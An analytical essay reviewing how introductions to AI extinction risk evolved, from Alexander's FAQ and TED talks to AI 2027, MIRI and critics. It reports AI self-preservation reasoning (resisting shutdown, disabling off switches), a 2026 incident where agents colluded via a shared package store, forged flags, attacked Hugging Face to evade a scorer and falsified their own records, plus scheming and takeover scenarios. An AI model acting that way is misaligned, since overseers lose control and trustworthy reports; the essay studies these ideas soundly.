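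He compares people facing a superintelligence to lions facing people. He cites Hitler's oratory and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune by posting a design on an internet forum, to show that one mind could gain power by persuasion or programming alone. Both are unusual successes. Many other people posted designs on forums and got nothing, so the cases show that one mind can gain power this way, but very little about how reliably a clever machine could do it.

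To address whether a superintelligence would be hostile, Alexander imagines telling one to cure cancer as quickly and surely as possible. It could do this by launching every nuclear missile, because killing everyone would eliminate cancer. To the objection that a clever machine would know nobody wanted this, he replies that it would know but wouldn't care. He compares this to people using contraception even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce.

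He answers "can't we turn it off?" with a flat "No". The machine in his example has a year to calculate as many digits of pi as it can.

- On its own hardware it would reach one trillion digits.
- If it spent a month taking over a supercomputer 200 times faster, it could calculate about 183 trillion in the remaining eleven months.
- If somebody switched it off at the start, it would calculate none.

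If a failed takeover means being switched off, the attempt is still worth making for the machine whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 in 183, or about half a per cent. By the same calculation, the machine would resist being switched off, even if nobody had programmed it with a survival instinct.

But the sums explain only why a superintelligence would resist. To explain how it could, Alexander refers readers to his earlier answers, in which a superintelligence copies itself across the internet or manipulates its guards. He concedes that a securely contained machine could do little to resist. His answer of "No" is therefore right for a machine that is already superintelligent and uncontained, but not for the computers his readers owned in 2016. He does explain how a machine might reach that state, using Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn, but only under the next question.

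### A calmer version

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, wanted the support of AI researchers. Early in 2015 it published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and accused the BBC of reporting it under a false headline. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) seems intended to prevent similar misreporting.

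After an early question on autonomous weapons, they describe AI's possible benefits and then turn to the general worry about its safety. They answer "It likely will" to the question of whether AI will simply do what people tell it, and then explain why a machine that finds its own methods may choose bad ones. They say nobody yet knows whether AI will turn out more like the internet or more like nuclear technology, and they don't use the word "extinction".

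Their main example has the same structure as Alexander's cancer cure. Someone who must reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco by any means closes the bridges from five to ten in the morning. This reduces traffic but defeats the purpose of reducing it. Nobody dies, so a reader can follow the logic without having to believe in a machine that seizes nuclear missiles, but the example gives no idea of the stakes.

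The Institute is less convincing on why people couldn't just switch an AI off. It raises this question together with one about malevolent machines, and replies first that military systems would be designed to resist unplugging, then that other AI systems might treat human control as an obstacle to their goals. It still doesn't explain how a machine would stop anyone from pulling the plug.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is even friendlier to sceptics. The writer sympathises with roboticists who are tired of newspaper pictures of metal monsters with red eyes, and explains that AI risk requires no robots, consciousness or malice. The page's example is a hydroelectric dam, whose builders flood an ants' nest without hating the ants. The writer also corrects people who are sure that superhuman AI will arrive this century, and argues that a modest research budget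 is justified even if disaster is unlikely, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that a fire is likely.

This is probably the better introduction for a reader inclined to dismiss the subject. It shows more accurately how much experts disagreed in 2015. Alexander better explains why some of them were alarmed, and he follows each objection further.

### Three talks

Bostrom (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, had under seventeen minutes on the TED stage and used examples he called cartoons. In his version of the smile example, the AI takes over the world and sticks electrodes into people's faces. He also told the story of King Midas, who wishes for gold and turns his daughter and his food into it. In response to the idea that people could switch an AI off, Bostrom asked where the internet's off switch is and why chimpanzees hadn't flicked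 humanity's. He said that people can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do it better. His question about the internet is the stronger part of the answer, because it applies to any machine that society has come to depend on, even one that doesn't scheme.

In his 2015 TED talk, Nick Bostrom told the audience that AI research had shifted from programmers writing knowledge in by hand to machine learning. A few minutes later he said, "Suppose we give an A.I. the goal", which seemed to assume that people would still specify an AI's goals directly.

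In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris told his listeners that a forecast of famine would horrify them, while "death by science fiction" was fun. He said he couldn't summon the right emotion either. He then offered three assumptions: intelligence is information processing, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He said that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must find fault with one of them.

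All three are plausible, and together they make superintelligence likely at some point, but they don't show that it would be dangerous. For that, Harris relied on an analogy with ants and on the undefended claim that even a slight difference between a machine's goals and human ones could destroy humanity. He also calculated that a machine thinking a million times faster than a team of researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, but Kevin Kelly's old objection applies, since researchers also have to wait for experiments.

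Harris said that he had no solution, but Russell (2017) offered one in *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He described a robot told to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a reason to stay on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so it disables its off switch. Russell proposed building machines that want what people want but are unsure what that is, and that learn it by watching people's choices. He told the audience that mathematicians could prove that such a robot would let a person switch it off.

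The proof is simple enough to show with invented numbers. A robot is considering a shortcut. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would value the shortcut at +10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −10.

- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

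If U is the unknown value of the action, waiting yields the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. The gain from waiting disappears if the robot is certain of U, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. When TED's Chris Anderson asked why not hardwire obedience to the off switch, Russell called that a terrible idea and began to describe a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. The proof assumes that the machine already has the right kind of uncertainty, so developers would still need a way to build it in.

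Russell also found hope in commercial incentives. He argued that companies have a strong incentive to get human values right early, because a household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy the whole industry. His talk is the most hopeful of the three and seems to have had the smallest audience. A transcript site lists about 1.5 million views for it, compared with 4.6 million for Bostrom's and 5 million for Harris's, but the counts are undated and Russell's talk was the newest.

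### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection of these years came from Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, who said he didn't worry about superintelligence for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is effective because it immediately conveys that the problem is remote and that worrying about it is slightly ridiculous.

Alexander took Ng's comparison literally. Suppose that Mars can feed 10 billion people, that 100 colonists arrive and double in number every twenty years, and that nobody worries until the planet is three-quarters full. The colonists would start worrying after about 523 years and have only about eight years to plan before the planet was full. (Alexander's own figures, 458 years and six, contain an error that doesn't affect the point.) Harris replied that it didn't matter when superintelligence would arrive, because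 nobody knew how long it would take to make it safe. He borrowed an analogy from Russell: if aliens announced that they would land in fifty years, people would not just count down the months.

Both replies show that a distant problem can deserve attention now, but not that such early work would be useful, which was reasonable to doubt when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. The Future of Life Institute treated Ng more fairly than either reply did, writing that he cared about AI safety but gave priority to nearer problems because he expected superhuman AI later than others did. People who knew him only from the Mars quotation would imagine a much wider disagreement.

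Other critics thought the introductions themselves were harmful. ITIF (2016), a technology-policy think tank, warned that myths about AI could inspire fears that would hold back the technology and the economy. Russell lost patience with his colleagues. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he listed arguments he had read or heard from AI researchers, including that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. By the definition used here, these experts' arguments are dismissal, unlike Ng's point about priorities.

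### From programmed goals to trained ones

Kelsey Piper's 2018 explainer for the news site Vox, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", combined approaches from both halves of the period. She began with Hawking and Musk, as Alexander had, and worked through nine questions, including the one about the off switch. She also gave readers real examples of systems that satisfied only the letter of a goal. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump and measured how far they got off the ground, but ended up with tall poles that toppled over.

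Piper still used the same underlying model as Bostrom, Urban and Alexander, who all describe an ideal agent. The agent has a goal that assigns a value to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest expected value. Harm comes from whatever its makers forgot to include in the goal.

Developers of modern AI don't write such a U into the system. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, θ, and gradually adjust those numbers to improve a score on training tasks. But many different settings of θ earn the same score. In the video game with the coin, an AI that has learned to finish the race scores as well as one that has learned to get the coin, until somebody moves the coin.

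Things can therefore go wrong in two ways. The score may fail to capture what people want, which is the old worry about genies that grant wishes too literally. Or, even if the score is fine, the system may learn some other aim that happened to score well.

Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" (2020) was among the first long introductions to take this seriously. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments, many of which fitted modern machine learning poorly. He broke the case into four claims, much like those of the standard argument, but one of them, that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, was a point earlier writers had hurried past. Ngo argued that intelligence alone doesn't make a system an agent, and that training has to develop the abilities an agent needs.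 One reader of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* called this far more cautious than the FAQ, which hardly touches the question.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used an analogy to explain AI risk to people who knew no machine learning. In "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021), she asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can set tests and trial tasks but can't judge the results very well. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help; some are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short run, even if it ruins the company; and some are Schemers, who have their own plans and behave perfectly until they have the job. All three kinds pass the child's tests. Cotra suggests that training an AI may resemble this hiring process,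 with the developers in the child's position.

By 2022, the 80,000 Hours problem profile had put similar reasoning into a careers guide. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote it, considered, like Carlsmith, systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. He separately discussed the objections he found strongest. He estimated that about 400 people were working directly on the problem, compared with the few dozen Alexander had counted six years earlier.

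The new explanations answered several objections to the earlier ones. "Just program it properly" no longer worked as a reply, because nobody programs the goals. "A clever machine would know what we meant" no longer worked either, because a Schemer knows exactly what the child wants but has other aims. Muehlhauser's complaint that most AI has no goals became a question about which kinds of training produce them. Writers could also point to experiments.

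These explanations lost some force in exchange. The paperclip story is easy to repeat, but repeating Cotra's argument requires explaining what training is and why good performance doesn't establish what a system has learned. The conclusion is also less certain. An ideal maximiser with the wrong goal resists shutdown by definition, whereas a trained system might resist, depending on what it has learned, and no one can say what it will want. Human villains also returned. The most memorable character in Cotra's essay is a crooked executive, although earlier writers had worked hard to persuade people that a dangerous AI needn't resemble a wicked person.

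Many newcomers kept encountering the older version. An editor's note on the *Superintelligence FAQ* now says that it is several years out of date. Alexander had written that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, and the note points out that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, outscored most people on the bar exam. One commenter, who had long used the FAQ to explain the basics, wrote in 2023 that it was still their first choice for laypeople but that they wanted a newer one. Months later another reader asked whether one had appeared, found it suspicious that none had, and suggested that people might be struggling to write a good case because the case was weak. The first commenter replied that there were plenty of other introductions but none quite like this one, and that much of its appeal was Alexander's prose, which was awkward to copy and hard to match.

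## How did written introductions change after ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who had never thought much about AI could talk to a chatbot for free. Writers no longer had to ask newcomers to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation or write a program. But they now had readers who wanted to know whether the product on their phone was dangerous, and the older introductions, with their examples of AIs making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, barely addressed that question.

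### A warning in one sentence

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The statement asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction as a priority, not that companies stop work, and it gave no reason to think that AI could cause extinction.

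CAIS left the argument out on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. CAIS wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS hoped to bring the subject into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme.

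The statement on AI extinction risk made it hard for newcomers to believe that only outsiders worried about AI. The signatories named in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, whereas the celebrities who had recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 did no AI research.

The drawback was that readers learned who was worried but not why. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The CAIS statement gives the stakes but not the odds, so a signatory could hold almost any estimate of the risk. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and an existential risk of more than 50% on another. CAIS also blurred its comparison with nuclear war. The statement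 ranks extinction from AI with nuclear war as a priority, but the press release is headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the danger.

### Catalogues of risk

Weeks later Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside gave the missing reasons in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023). They begin by observing that the modern world is unusual, because for most of history people saw little change in a lifetime, and that AI could speed change up again. They sort the dangers into four groups: malicious use, competition that pushes companies and armies to cut corners, accidents in badly run organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. For each group they list hazards, tell a short story about how things might go wrong, and propose measures such as legal liability for developers and tighter access to systems that could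 help someone make a biological weapon. They give no numerical estimate of the overall risk.

Carlsmith's version of the standard argument is a chain of premises, so doubt about any one of them lowers the probability of the conclusion. In a catalogue of dangers, each item instead raises the chance that at least one will happen. If four independent dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. (The figures are invented, and real dangers aren't independent, since competition makes accidents more likely.) A reader who finds rogue AI absurd can still take the subject seriously because of the other dangers on the list. But a long list can also impress readers by its length, even though each item needs its own argument.

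Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a common proposal for preventing misuse, keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those few. Hendrycks and colleagues had included concentration of power in their list of hazards, so they were aware of the conflict, but a list is a poor way to decide which danger to accept more of.

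The International AI Safety Reports follow this design and have official backing from some thirty countries. Bengio chairs them, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They start with what current AI can do, then divide the risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They recommend no policies. On loss of control, the 2025 report recorded that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This describes the disagreement accurately but leaves readers to settle it themselves. The reports also go out of date quickly. Bengio's team acknowledged that the field was moving too fast for one report a year and issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

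Journalists have found catalogues of risks useful. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 report for the reassuring point that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. It also charts a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the chance that each of several risks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. Estimates ran from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. "Catastrophic" presumably means something well short of extinction here, since the figure for false information would otherwise make no sense, but readers could easily miss that under a headline about AI killing everyone.

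### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells the next few years as a story. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) introduced it to newspaper readers as "a detailed fictional scenario". Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. Scott Alexander, who had written the *Superintelligence FAQ*, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario opens by predicting that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The PDF version then warns readers against dismissing this as hype.

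The plot runs roughly as follows.

1. Through 2026 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AIs that are good at programming and uses them to speed up its own research.
2. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. The company's lead shrinks, and so does its room for caution.
3. The AIs take over the research and improve their successors. In about a year they go from automating programming to superintelligence.
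4. Staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.
5. If the committee votes to race on, people hand over more and more decisions to the AIs, which kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer kind of AI, and humanity survives.

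Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained its design in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). People often said that AI might take over but didn't work out what that would look like, and he thought a scenario felt more real than an abstract argument and was easier to finish. He and his co-authors added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate how certain they were of disaster. They tried to write an ending in which humanity had enough time to be confident of success, but couldn't make it realistic.

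Lifland says the authors aimed for what they thought most likely on the main points but had to invent details that were individually improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals they assigned to the AIs a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have misled readers. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A realistic story therefore has to contain some unlikely events, and critics can call any of them far-fetched.

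The date in the title of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* caused more trouble, because some readers understandably took it as a deadline. Since November 2025, the online version has carried a note explaining that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely single year can still have a probability well below 50%. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began and had moved later by the time of publication, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting.

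In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal criticized the forecasts behind the date. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of task an AI could complete would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, then even infinitely many doublings take only five years, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … adds up to 60 months. Under that assumption, AIs could complete tasks of unlimited length within five years, however short the tasks they started with. The forecasters conceded some errors and revised their model, but they defended the basic idea, arguing that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, effectively has no limit.

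Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the ending. He argued that if AI can transform medicine and industry by 2030, people should also have far better defences against engineered diseases and hacking. In the story, though, the AIs wait until they are running nearly everything, which would include the defences. Buterin's objection holds if people still have other AIs they can trust by then.

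The AI Futures Project describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and planned prizes for the best alternatives. This invites readers to argue, but the project doesn't suggest what they could do about the catastrophe it describes. A video retelling later brought the story to people who were unlikely to visit the website.

### The uncompromising case

MIRI posted *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, a month before its leaders' book came out. The piece was meant as a free introduction for people who might not buy the book. It starts from AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a person can, and almost immediately concludes that the expected outcome is human extinction.

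The explanation of why AI might be dangerous has changed a good deal since the paperclip example. MIRI now thinks a badly worded goal is not the realistic danger, because developers are nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. They grow an AI through training, which MIRI compares to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with the whip, but it still doesn't share your desire to stay alive.

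MIRI also answers Kevin Kelly's old objection that thinking is not the same as getting things done. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people would do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI grants that it would not invent things 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip 100 times faster. But it argues that a fast thinker would plan carefully and run few tests, as the designers of space probes do. That would shorten the delay, but nobody knows by how much.

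As a remedy, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for the whole AI industry by tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. The proposal adapts an idea that sceptics used to raise as an objection, when they asked why people couldn't switch a dangerous AI off. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who wouldn't support a ban, since it could also help in smaller emergencies.

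The tone drew criticism even from sympathetic readers. *The Problem* claims that once AI can do something at all, it very soon becomes far better at it than any human. A reader on LessWrong, where MIRI had reposted the text, objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and much else. The person who replied agreed that the line was "decidedly hyperbolic". *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) still called the text a mostly good introduction.

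Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. It begins by recalling the CAIS statement, which both had signed and considered a severe understatement. They are nearly certain that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Parables introduce the chapters, and the middle of the book follows an AI called Sable as it escapes and takes over. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would stop anyone from gathering more than a few advanced chips without supervision, enforced by military strikes if necessary. A listener who heard only the headline version could miss that the prediction depends on someone building superintelligence. The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* kept the condition, reporting Soares's view that time was running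 out to stop such an AI. In interviews Soares relied heavily on the contrast between "grown" and "crafted" machines, which Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) used to introduce him.

Reviewers disagreed about almost everything, including the prose, which the *Guardian*'s reviewer found clear and the *New York Times*' reviewer found tiresome. Alexander, who shares many of the authors' fears, thought the Sable story was needlessly dramatic science fiction. That is a serious fault in a book for people inclined to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but if the authors had left the story out, critics could have complained that they never say how the catastrophe would happen.

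The philosopher William MacAskill complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* slides from the claim that developers can't align AI perfectly to the claim that AI will want something utterly alien. An AI whose goals are slightly off target might serve people badly without trying to kill them. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, an assumption it barely defends. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the case needs no such leap. However gradually AIs become able to overpower humanity, he argued, methods that people tested only on weaker systems will then have to work the first time. His reply is stronger than the book's own story, in which the leap is quick, but critics can still argue that a slow approach would give people many near-dangerous systems to learn from.

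### The sceptical alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They open by saying that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", and they compare it to electricity, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They reject the habit, common to hopeful and fearful writers, of treating AI as a separate species.

Their main argument is that AI will take effect slowly. A laboratory may invent a method in a year, but companies then have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and armies have to reorganise their work before the method changes much. Where mistakes are costly, people adopt new tools slowly and under rules. A system would have to prove itself in many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one, so a machine that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paperclip AI would never be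 given a large job. MIRI would answer with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine behaves well in small jobs in order to be trusted with a large one.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of extinction and have argued elsewhere that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. They recommend resilience, which includes better defences, more monitoring and more institutions able to absorb a shock. These measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, though nobody would expect them to be enough if MIRI is right.

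*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. It accepts some of the policy conclusions in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, but holds that they follow from AI being abnormal. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, praised the essay's title as worthy of a bumper sticker but predicted that people would misinterpret it, in a constructive way. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, disappointed users embraced the essay, misreading it as a statement that AI had stalled. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new admirers that they might not have understood the essay, since its argument never depended on how good one model was.

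In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint article listing what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that present AI is a normal technology, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be one if it arrived soon. They differed mostly over whether such AI would arrive soon. The two titles alone would not show a newcomer how much the two sides agreed on.

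### From thought experiments to an incident report

By 2025 writers could cite some real AI behaviour. MIRI points to "Sleeper Agents" (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions and found that it kept them secret during safety tests. The experiment showed that hidden aims can survive testing, but because the researchers had planted them, it gave much less evidence about whether such aims arise by themselves.

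The July 2026 incident was different because nobody had planned it. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had described the problem five years earlier in her essay about the child hiring a chief executive.

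OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could break into software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages while looking for a way to cheat, and they turned the store into a message board. Over about five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to forge the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they set out to learn how it worked, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

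Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

The agents' behavior is much better evidence for the standard argument than the paperclip thought experiment. Their aim only resembled the one OpenAI intended, and it gave them reasons to deceive their overseers and break into computers, which no one had told them to do. In Cotra's terms, though, they look more like Sycophants than Schemers, because they were trying to get a passing score and METR found no plan to take over anything. The investigation was limited because the three researchers had six days on site, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential details.

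In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it was a failure of ordinary security, with ordinary remedies such as proper isolation and better monitoring. The two views are partly compatible, since better isolation would probably have stopped these agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do. Focus groups later discussed the incident, and their reactions bear on how an introduction should open.

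### "How, exactly?"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Four days later, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) embedded a copy of the post that showed 167 million views. No written introduction to AI risk had come near that figure, though a view means only that the post appeared on a screen.

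Coxon's posts warned of the danger from AI but explained little about how AI would cause it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, and thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence.

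News outlets quickly published explanations. Scribner's article, which came out the next day, was short but informative and accurate. It described two routes to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It listed estimates of p(doom) from "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy), and included Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. It also warned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The summary of Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, was blunter, saying that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". The word "could" is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-two chance.

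Other outlets explained the people involved. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, and NPR published a guide to the factions. Similar guides had existed since 2023, when *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* separated those who feared a distant catastrophe from those alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* began as a talk for new AI journalists, and discloses that a funder of the author's employer is "a major player in this story". Such guides help newcomers understand why experts contradict each other in public, but they also make it tempting to judge each claim by who benefits from it rather than by whether it is true.

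Coxon had insisted that warnings of extinction from AI were "not a marketing stunt", but Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, mentioned the theories that big companies wanted regulation to burden their smaller rivals and that they needed to keep investors excited. Archer then put both aside and asked how an AI that was far cleverer than people and wanted them all dead would kill eight billion of them.

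Neil Steinberg of the *Chicago Sun-Times* had the same difficulty. One of his neighbours was worried and another was storing freeze-dried food, but nobody had told him what the danger was. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, he asked Google's Gemini. It gave him the paperclip maximiser, the best-known example from Bostrom's paper of twenty-three years earlier, and explained that an AI would neutralise any humans in its way. Steinberg wrote "Again, how?" because he still didn't know how an AI would do that.

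The introductions of 2025 take opposite approaches to explaining how an AI could defeat humanity. *AI 2027* names a weapon and a year, which is satisfying but almost certainly wrong in detail. MIRI says that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The argument is reasonable, but it sounds evasive to someone who doubts that the machine could win at all, because chess programs have beaten people many times and no AI has ever defeated humanity.

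In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer argued that killing everyone would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, enough to start again. This counts against any scenario in which a single weapon kills everyone. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's argument, in which the AI keeps building factories and using up land and energy after the first attack, and the survivors cannot stop it.

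## What do videos explain, and what do their audience figures show?

People who make videos about AI risk have to leave out more than writers do. A reader can skim an FAQ or jump to the question that bothers them, but a viewer gets the points in the maker's order and at the maker's speed, and most leave before the end. So video makers have usually explained one part of the argument well, or told a story and left most of the argument out. They also know how many minutes people watched, while writers seldom know how long people read. They have used these figures to compare videos with one another and with other ways of spending money.

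### One idea at a time

Robert Miles, who had praised Tim Urban's essay, became known through Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, before starting his own channel. In a 2017 Computerphile video, he imagines a robot that has to make tea. A small child is in its way, so the owner reaches for the stop button. Miles then goes through the obvious fixes one by one.

1. If the robot values only tea, it fights the owner off, because a robot that is off makes no tea.
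2. If the owner makes being off worth as much as tea, the robot presses the button itself straight away, since that is quicker than making tea.
3. If the robot gets the reward only when the owner presses the button, it has a reason to trick or frighten the owner into pressing it.

This is the problem of Omohundro's chess robot, but viewers also see why the first fixes they would think of don't work. They learn little about how likely such a machine is, or how a modern AI would come to have goals at all. Miles covered other steps of the argument on his own channel, in one video about why intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, another about instrumental convergence, and later ones about aims that arise in training. Together the videos come close to the standard argument, but many people will have seen only one.

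Rational Animations makes cartoons, several of them based on Yudkowsky's old essays. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting machine to get her far away from the building. The building explodes and throws her clear, which kills her. Another video describes a real accident at OpenAI in 2019, when a flipped sign in the code rewarded a language model for the text that human raters liked least, and the model learned to write obscenities. The accident is better evidence than the fable because it happened. But both videos are about a machine that pursues a badly specified goal, and neither explains how a system trained on a sound score might still learn a different goal.

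The video with the widest scope is "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" (2024) by Kurzgesagt, an animation channel that had about 24 million subscribers in 2025. It traces intelligence from the first simple brains to humans, then to machines that might improve themselves until nobody can understand them. It gives newcomers a good sense of why superintelligence would matter, but gives much less time to why a superintelligence would pursue harmful goals, the step that people most often dispute.

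"Slaughterbots" (2017), by the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, is about misuse. An executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film combines technologies that already exist. Viewers can understand the danger without knowing any theory about machine goals, because the drones do exactly what their owners want.

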